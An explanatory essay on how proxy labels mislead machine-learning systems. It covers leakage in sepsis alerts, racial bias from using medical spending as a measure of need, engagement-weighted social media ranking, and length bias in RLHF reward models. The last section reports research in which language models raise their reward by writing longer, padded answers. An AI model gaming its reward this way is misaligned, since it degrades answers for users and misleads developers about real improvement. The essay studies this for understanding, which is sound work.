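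Engineered features can also duplicate the label, which is a form of leakage. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review of published models, describes a study that calculated patients' estimated kidney filtration rate and added it as a predictor, although doctors use that rate to define the disease. The review found that reported accuracy rose with the severity of leakage, but models without leakage were still 92.5 to 97.5 percent accurate, so high accuracy alone does not prove leakage.

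### Three questions for each feature

A team can catch many leaks by asking when each feature enters the record, who or what records it, and whether it would exist if the event were not happening and nobody suspected it. For a sepsis alert, the answers might look like this:

| Feature | When it enters the record | Who or what records it | Would it exist without sepsis or suspicion of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
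| Age | At admission | Admissions clerk | Yes |
| Heart rate from a routine check | Every few hours | Nurse or monitor | Yes |
| Number of extra checks overnight | During the night | Nurse | Often not |
| Lactate result | After a doctor orders the test | Laboratory | Often not |
| Antibiotic order | When a doctor decides to treat | Doctor | Only for another infection or as a precaution |
| Billing code for sepsis | After discharge | Billing staff | No |

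A high lactate value is useful information about the patient, but any recorded value also shows that a doctor ordered the test. A model can use both pieces of information, even if the team meant to include only the value.

Checking when a feature enters the record catches information from the future. Rosset and colleagues recommend fixing a prediction time for each case and using only data as they stood at that moment. This can be difficult, because databases often overwrite old values. When some of them helped IBM predict which companies would buy its products, they wanted to add words from the companies' websites but had only the current versions. The name of an IBM product, Websphere, seemed to predict a purchase, but companies probably mentioned it because they had already bought it. The team removed the obvious product names by hand but could not rule out subtler leaks.

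A time limit of this kind would not exclude an antibiotic order, because the order comes before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. The team also has to consider what the person receiving the alert already knows, which is why Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign of treatment. They also warn that training on data from after treatment begins may lead a model to rely on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis that has leaked into the data.

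Removing every order from the features would be the simplest rule, but it would discard some useful information. A culture from a stay two months ago may show that a patient is prone to infections, and it doesn't reveal what today's doctor thinks. A team could remove only the orders from the current stay, then test the model on patients for whom no one has ordered anything yet. At Michigan, 573 of the 3,766 sepsis patients met the formal criteria without any relevant order. An early alert could have made the most difference for these patients, but they make up only 15 percent of the cases from which a model would learn.

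## Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

Engineers construct a model's label as well as its features. The sepsis alerts failed largely through features that revealed doctors' suspicions, but a model with sound features can still fail if its label is a poor proxy for the intended quantity. A poor label is also harder to notice than a poor feature. Replacing a bad feature with a better one usually raises the model's accuracy, but accuracy is measured against the label, so a model with the wrong label can do very well on the test and still miss what its owner wants to know. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes the racial bias that results from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

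Their examples come from American health care, where many health systems have used predictions of patients' costs to decide who needs extra help.

### Choosing patients for extra help

In care-management programmes, dedicated nurses coordinate treatment for patients with complex illnesses, who also get additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so a health system has to choose whom to enrol. Ideally it would pick the people who would benefit most. In practice it assumes these are the people with the greatest need for care and buys software to identify them.

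Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm's features came from one year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the next year.

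At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. The researchers obtained scores and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of whom had insurance.

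With both sets of data, the researchers could compare the health of people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

Comparing the two groups' average scores would not have revealed this. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. But Black patients averaged 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so their scores should have been even higher.

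To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients from below it for as long as each swap brought in someone sicker. The share of Black patients above that percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A real model would probably change the share by less than the simulation did, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was predicting, which nobody knows in advance. The simulation also never brought in sicker white patients from below the threshold, which a model that ranked everyone by illness would do.

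### How a better cost model can choose worse

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A team that checked the algorithm's predictions against spending would have found little wrong.

However, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that even insured patients may struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic, and that trust in doctors also matters. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive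 care.

Spending therefore reflects both how much care people need and how much of it they can get. Suppose there are two equally ill groups of five patients. In each group, full treatment would cost $10,000 for the healthiest patient and $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 for the others. Group A gets all the care it needs, but Group B gets only 70 percent, so spending on its patients is $7,000, $14,000, $21,000, $28,000 and $35,000. The programme has four places, which should go to the two sickest patients in each group.

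A simple model uses only each patient's level of illness and predicts the average cost at that level. A more accurate model also uses past spending, which shows who tends to get less care.

| Model | Average error in predicted cost | Places for group A | Places for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses illness only | $4,500 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses illness and past spending | $0 | 3 | 1 |

The second model predicts every cost exactly but selects the wrong people. It gives the last available place to group A's third-sickest patient, whose care costs $30,000, instead of group B's second-sickest, whose care costs $28,000.

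More accurate cost predictions don't always have this effect. If the simple model had lacked an important diagnosis, adding it would have improved both the predictions and the choice of patients. Information about who is ill and information about who gets less care both make spending predictions more accurate, but the second kind makes the choice of patients worse.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found a similar effect in artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to mimic the real ones. When they trained a cost model without race, white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race as a feature removed the difference in cost at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions. A team that added race to correct this apparent flaw would have made it harder for sick Black patients to get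 help.

### Strokes and stroke codes

In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) had described the related problem that health data measure both features and labels imperfectly. In their stroke study, colonoscopy and other signs of heavy health care use were among the strongest predictors.

The label was a billing code. According to Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, a stroke produces one only if the person has access to medical care, decides to see a doctor and gets the right tests, and someone then adds the code to their chart. Insurance, childcare and bias in diagnosis can all affect whether this happens.

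Suppose 1,000 people have had a colonoscopy and 1,000 have not, and 20 people in each group have a stroke. If doctors diagnose and bill for 18 of the strokes in the first group and 9 in the second, a colonoscopy will appear to double the risk of stroke. The gap in diagnosis is probably smaller in practice, because people who have a severe stroke usually go to hospital. Testing the model on new records from the same hospitals would not expose the error, since those records would have the same gaps. A check for label leakage would not catch it either, because the colonoscopy comes before the stroke and doesn't depend on anyone suspecting one.

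A clinic that used such a model to offer stroke prevention would favour people who already see doctors often.

### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters by training three new models on the hospital's data, using the same features and method but different labels. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The researchers then took the 3 percent of test patients whom each model scored highest and calculated these patients' share of all costs and illness.

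| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it had learned to predict. Comparing their accuracy therefore cannot settle which label to use, since a team would keep the first model if it judged them by cost and the third if it judged them by illness. The choice of label modestly changed the share of costs or illness that the models captured, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

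Avoidable cost still measures spending, but poor access can raise it rather than lower it, because people who cannot easily see a doctor may put off treatment until they need emergency care. Black patients in the study made fewer ordinary outpatient visits than white patients but almost twice as many emergency visits, 0.35 a year compared with 0.19. Some of that difference must reflect Black patients' worse health.

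After the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

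That figure may overstate the improvement. If the health part of the index relied on chronic conditions, the test favoured the new label, just as testing against spending had favoured the old one. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can greatly reduce this kind of bias without a new algorithm or features.

According to a news report that the AI Incident Database reposted, the manufacturer, Optum, called the study's conclusion "misleading" and said hospitals should combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. At the hospital in the study, the added information made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled, which was 19.2 percent. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. By the researchers' own test, the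 gap between the actual share and the random one could easily be due to chance.

### The case for predicting cost

Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, also defended the label. New York's financial and health regulators had told the company to stop using Impact Pro unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. The company replied that the cost model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

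Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted spending. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer also noted that many datasets include cost data and that the data need no cleaning. For some models, such as the Medicare Advantage payment formula, spending is the right thing to predict.

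Total cost is a doubtful target even for a hospital that only wants to save money. Regular calls from a nurse won't make a planned hip replacement cheaper, though they might prevent an emergency admission for heart failure. According to evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing such emergencies and do not reduce costs overall. A hospital with purely financial aims would therefore have good reason to predict avoidable cost instead. In the experiment, doing so also raised the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 21 percent.

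None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Some of the sickest patients may be too ill for a nurse to keep them out of hospital, while someone with a single badly managed condition might gain a lot. A health system could measure the benefit directly by offering places to a random selection of eligible patients and comparing their later health with that of the others.

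### Whether any record measures need

Diagnoses and test results are closer to need than spending is, but they also depend on access to care. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use algorithms. A patient has to see a doctor to receive a diagnosis, and a clinic can measure blood pressure only in people who come in. Milliman, a consulting firm that sells risk scores, similarly said in 2020 that insurance claims may not record the illnesses of people who have trouble getting care.

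If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients than in White patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded one, which was 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients. Diagnosis counts also depend on how thoroughly doctors and billing staff record illnesses, and experience with Medicare Advantage suggests that recording can change when payment depends on it.

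The playbook recommends comparing several measures of need. In the 2019 study, blood tests and blood pressure readings generally agreed with the diagnosis counts, which strengthens the finding because a blood test result does not depend on how a doctor codes an illness. But all these measures leave out people who never see a doctor, so their agreement cannot rule out a shared error. Mhasawade and colleagues face the same difficulty because their method for identifying a biased label requires at least one unbiased label for comparison, and they had to assume that chronic conditions could serve as one.

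Sometimes outside evidence shows how much a label misses. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses an estimate that 29 percent of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance. Suppose 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured people each include 100 with diabetes. Their records will contain 84 diagnosed cases among the insured and 71 among the uninsured. A model trained on these diagnoses, with insurance status as a feature, will predict a lower risk for uninsured people. A clinic that used it to decide whom to screen would test fewer of them, even though 29 of them have undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 16 of the insured.

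Dividing each group's recorded cases by the share that doctors find, 0.84 and 0.71, gives the correct figure of 100 for both groups. The paper builds a more elaborate version of this correction into its model and reports better predictions of actual diabetes on a range of measures. Without the correction, adding insurance status to an ordinary regression made its predictions worse. As in the cost example, the extra feature helped the model learn the label's errors.

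This approach needs a reliable estimate of what the label misses. For diabetes, researchers can test the blood of a sample of people, including those who never see a doctor, but they have no comparable test for a person's overall need for care. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes some measurement bias as inevitable, and as especially harmful when it tilts labels against a vulnerable group. It also notes that existing methods for correcting biased labels rely on simplifying assumptions.

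### Starting from the decision

A team can choose a label that suits the decision the model will inform, rather than look for one perfect measure of need. The playbook gives the example of models that predict missed appointments. Their label usually counts every missed appointment, so it doesn't separate patients who had no way to reach the clinic from those who chose not to come. A clinic that wants to offer transport needs to know which patients had trouble getting there.

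The playbook also describes a project with a hospital emergency department, which used a standard index to decide whom doctors should see first. The index relies partly on how many tests and treatments a patient will probably receive, which varies with race and insurance. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the project team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes that the hospital already recorded. Judged against this label, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in white patients than in Black ones.

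Building a label of this kind takes time and medical expertise, whereas a developer can get spending data directly from insurance claims. Obermeyer (2024) stated in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He did not name them or estimate how many hospitals used them. He added that many developers still claimed their cost predictions measured "health risks" or "health needs".

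Obermeyer proposed that Medicare and other public programmes require developers to disclose what their algorithms predict. The programmes would also check the predictions on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Neither step would require developers to reveal how their algorithms work. With disclosure, a hospital would at least know that it was buying a forecast of spending. But if the independent check also measured spending, the algorithm in the 2019 study would pass, so the evaluators would need to compare its scores with patients' health as well.

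## Predicted engagement in social media feeds

Unlike the care-management software, which predicted only medical spending, the software behind a social media feed predicts many labels, such as whether a user will like, comment on or share a post. The company decides how much each label should count. These actions are all proxies, because users want posts that are worth their time and the company wants users who keep coming back.

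### Predictions and weights

When someone opens a social media app, the software gathers posts it could show. Classifiers trained on past behaviour then estimate the chance that this person will take each action on each post. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe this weighted sum as the typical core of a feed, though the full formula often has hundreds of other terms. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarises a workshop with experts from seven large platforms.

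Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and the software has to order two posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photos | 20% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A stranger's rant about a cycle lane | 5% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The rant ranks above the photos once a comment counts for more than 7.5 likes. The predictions are the same whichever post comes first, and they may be perfectly accurate. Records of what users did cannot show which order is better, because they don't show whether people were glad to have seen a post.

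Companies rank by engagement because doing so keeps people on the platform. Several have left some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to continue using it. In 2020 experiments, such a feed reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. It also showed users more posts from untrustworthy sources, probably because the normal ranking included measures of quality as well as engagement.

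### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company responded in January 2018 by introducing a ranking metric called "meaningful social interactions". Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the metric would help prioritise personal connections, as Gizmodo recounts in its release of internal documents.

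The essay *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the weights Facebook gave to different interactions. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

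To help set these values, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. This finding supports the multipliers for friends more strongly than it supports valuing a comment at 30 times a like.

Beginning in 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed that the post had made a stronger impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). But all five emojis, including the angry face, had the same weight. A violent image that made many people angry could therefore rise in the feed as fast as a wedding photo that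 many people loved.

One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to an extract in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. Cunningham and colleagues cite another internal analysis, which used surveys asking whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2 percent, got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average. Strict selection on a noisy proxy would produce this pattern if the proxy's errors were largest for bad posts, but the pattern could also arise because posts with wide reach are seen by people they were never meant for.

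Facebook later changed the weights, and by September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, and engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. The extra weight on anger may therefore have done little even to raise engagement, the company's own goal. In 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

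Canal Meio reports that Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions of the metric before launch and that its goal was to improve people's experience. Facebook's own experiments offer modest support for the idea that people's experience improved. In a 2018 comparison, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent relative to users who did not get it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

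### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The Facebook documents show which posts drew reactions, but a user might see angry posts because they follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom users follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

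The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
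| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, so engagement carries some information about what people want. For political tweets, however, they said they preferred the chronological ones. The same ranking weights can therefore work tolerably for topics such as hobbies but badly for politics.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered a single period. Survey answers about what people want to see are also a proxy, since someone who enjoys political quarrels may be reluctant to admit it. However, GPT-4 gave similar results when it rated the tweets' anger and hostility, so those findings do not depend only on readers' judgements.

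### Experiments that changed real feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured changes in people's attitudes rather than their reactions to individual tweets. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in summer 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching feeds in either direction had no detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

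Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not shift their political views back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect earlier ranking, so comparisons like the Twitter audit may understate the total effect of ranking.

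In a study published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues kept X's ranked feed but used a browser extension to move hostile political posts lower for ten days. This narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Milli and colleagues note that users liked and shared posts as much as before.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, run around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The alternatives included promoting compassionate or well-reasoned posts and adding news from a range of credible sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points. That is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

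Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize time spent on the site, since outsiders were able to raise it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect on phone use is unknown. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those who received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, so making people less hostile to their political opponents may not make a feed more enjoyable.

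### Authors who write for the ranking

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while authors kept writing for an audience whose feeds were mostly unchanged. The experiments therefore mainly measure how a ranking selects among existing posts, rather than how it can change which posts people write.

Suppose a user adds "Bet you can't guess where this is!" to some holiday photos, and the chance of a comment rises from 1 to 3 percent. The caption doesn't make the photos more worth seeing, but it raises their predicted engagement score by 0.1 if comments have a weight of 5, and by 0.6 if the weight is 30. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model of loan applicants, a heavier weight on a feature gives people more reason to manipulate it.

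It can be hard to tell the ranking's selection of posts apart from authors' adaptation to it. If 10% of posts are provocations, a chronological feed of ten posts contains one on average, while a ranked feed of the same length might contain four. Suppose authors notice that provocations succeed and raise their share to 30% of posts. The chronological feed now contains three on average. If the ranked feed contains six, an audit comparing the two will find the same difference of three as before, even though both feeds have become more provocative.

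Evidence of adaptation comes mostly from publishers and internal documents. In 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying. The list drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's posts about animals and self-care struggled to reach users. Peretti blamed the new metric, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). He was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, but he was describing an incentive that his own company faced.

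Some publishers had no interest in the subjects their pages covered. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular Facebook pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They mostly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement.

Nobody has measured how much of the anger in feeds comes from authors adapting to the ranking. To do so, a company would have to change the ranking for a whole community of authors and readers and compare that community with similar ones. Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative rankings would do more good if a platform adopted them fully, because authors would have a reason to write more constructively. Authors might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking treated as constructive.

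### Asking users

Platforms can ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so companies train another model to predict the answers for everyone else. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Workshop participants also said that people often answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

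Meta asks users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts their answers, partly from the main system's engagement predictions. The model was right about 63.2 percent of the videos it identified as good matches, compared with 48.3 percent for the older rules. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent.

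The new label is closer to what people say they want, but the ranking uses a predicted answer, and that prediction still depends partly on engagement. A video can also match someone's interests without being accurate or good for them. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent in the same test, so Meta did not have to choose between engagement and matching people's interests, and the results do not show which it would have put first.

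Survey answers can introduce a bias of their own. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 tweets for each participant by whether that person said they wanted to see them, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the participant's own side were removed, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Sets of only 20 tweets may have contained few civil posts from political opponents.

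Settings such as "show me less of this" let users state a preference directly, so the platform doesn't have to predict it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes such controls as the most robust guide to what users value in the long term, where the data exist. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users used any control other than choosing whom to follow.

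### Fitting weights to long-term retention

A company could also choose the weights that make people most likely to still be using the app months later. This replaces a quick proxy with a slower one that authors cannot easily fake. In 2012, for example, YouTube began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run.

Retention takes too long to measure in an ordinary test, so companies usually rely on early results. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, agreed that an early gain seldom turns into a later loss. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments.

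Changes to content quality are one of the main exceptions, and ending a test of them early can make the worse feed look better. Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

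Staff can also exploit an early metric. Suppose people in past experiments who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. A team that wants good results could send everyone a notification on day 7. Activity that day would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 well.

Some companies look for better early signs that users will return. Pinterest tried predicting whether users would return to posts they had saved, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on saved posts rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent in a two-month test. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta instead asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They found that the answers predicted next-day return better than engagement or other surveys did.

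Next-day return is still a weak proxy for lasting value, because someone may open an app every morning to check for insulting replies. The company's goal is retention, which matches the user's goal only if people leave when a feed stops being worth their time.

### Approval from opposing groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides respond to well. A post with 100 likes from one party may just be an attack on the other, but a post with 50 likes from each is less likely to be one. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality.

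In Stray and colleagues' experiment, one version of the feed used a language model to find political posts that both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. This version reduced time on X, and its estimated reduction in polarization was not statistically significant. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage significantly reduced polarization, by 0.042 standard deviations.

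These methods use agreement or tone as a proxy for value. A warning about pollution in one neighbourhood may matter greatly to residents but interest nobody else. If an automated classifier judges tone, an author can also put a misleading claim in compassionate language.

### X's code without hand-built features

In January 2026 X published new code for its "For You" feed. The company had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Engineers no longer specify inputs such as how often two users interact. Instead, a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, works directly from the record of what each user liked, replied to and shared.

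This removes one source of error, since authors cannot target a hand-built feature that no longer exists. But the final score is still "a weighted combination of these predicted engagements", according to X's description of the code. People still choose which actions to predict and how much each counts, and, as with medical spending, better predictions cannot correct a poor choice of label. If someone often replies to posts that annoy them, a better model will predict those replies more accurately and, as long as replies have a large positive weight, show that person more annoying posts.

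The weights varied widely even before the new system. A file in the code that Twitter released in 2023 valued a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered at 75, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. In August 2026, X added its working weights to the published code. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Raising the predicted chance of a copied link by 0.1 percentage points therefore adds as much to the score as raising the predicted chance of a like by 4 percentage points.

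There is a reasonable case for such a weight, because copying a link takes more effort than a tap, and experts at the 2024 workshop generally thought that actions requiring more effort were better signs that a user would stay. But people also copy links to mock a post elsewhere, and the poster can ask readers to do it. About two weeks after the weights appeared, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians and marketers how video, chains of replies and penalties for links affect their reach.

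X also subtracts points for negative reactions, which could offset some of the reward a post gets for annoying people. Such reactions are rare; at Facebook, people used them only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook used them to predict which posts a person would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

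## Answer length in reward models for language models

A language model trained to maximize a score writes new answers, while a social media feed only chooses among existing posts. The model's answers can therefore expose weaknesses in the score that existing text would not. One of the best-documented weaknesses is that scores tend to favor long answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict these choices. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

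The reward model gives each answer a score, *R*. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). That chance is 73 percent if answer 1 scores 1 point higher and 88 percent if it scores 2 points higher. The label is a person's choice, which is a proxy for the answer's quality. The reward model is a neural network that learns its features from the text, so no engineer specifies them.

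Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the algorithm maximises *R* − λ × KL. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model's probabilities for different answers differ from the starting model's; it is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A higher λ increases the penalty.

### How length earns reward

Someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap may prefer the longer of two answers because it mentions turning off the water first. The reward model's training data records which answer was preferred, but not why. If this happens often, the reward model can predict preferences better by giving longer answers higher scores, and length is much easier to detect than a missing step. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

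In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in language models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and conversations for which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies (RLCD). They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

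| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins when the reward was length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

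The longer answer won only slightly more than half of the comparisons, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the few comparisons that were easy for the reward models. The models learned little from most comparisons, and when they made confident predictions, including wrong ones, they mostly scored the longer answer higher.

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers compared the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the rewards of these answers barely increased. The estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a heavier KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, 15 percent of the reward gain was not due to length.

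The last row of the table shows models trained without a reward model. Their reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, yet they did about as well as models trained normally. An automated judge picked the winners, and it may favour long answers too, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training did, yet those longer answers won only 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

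### What newer reward models favour

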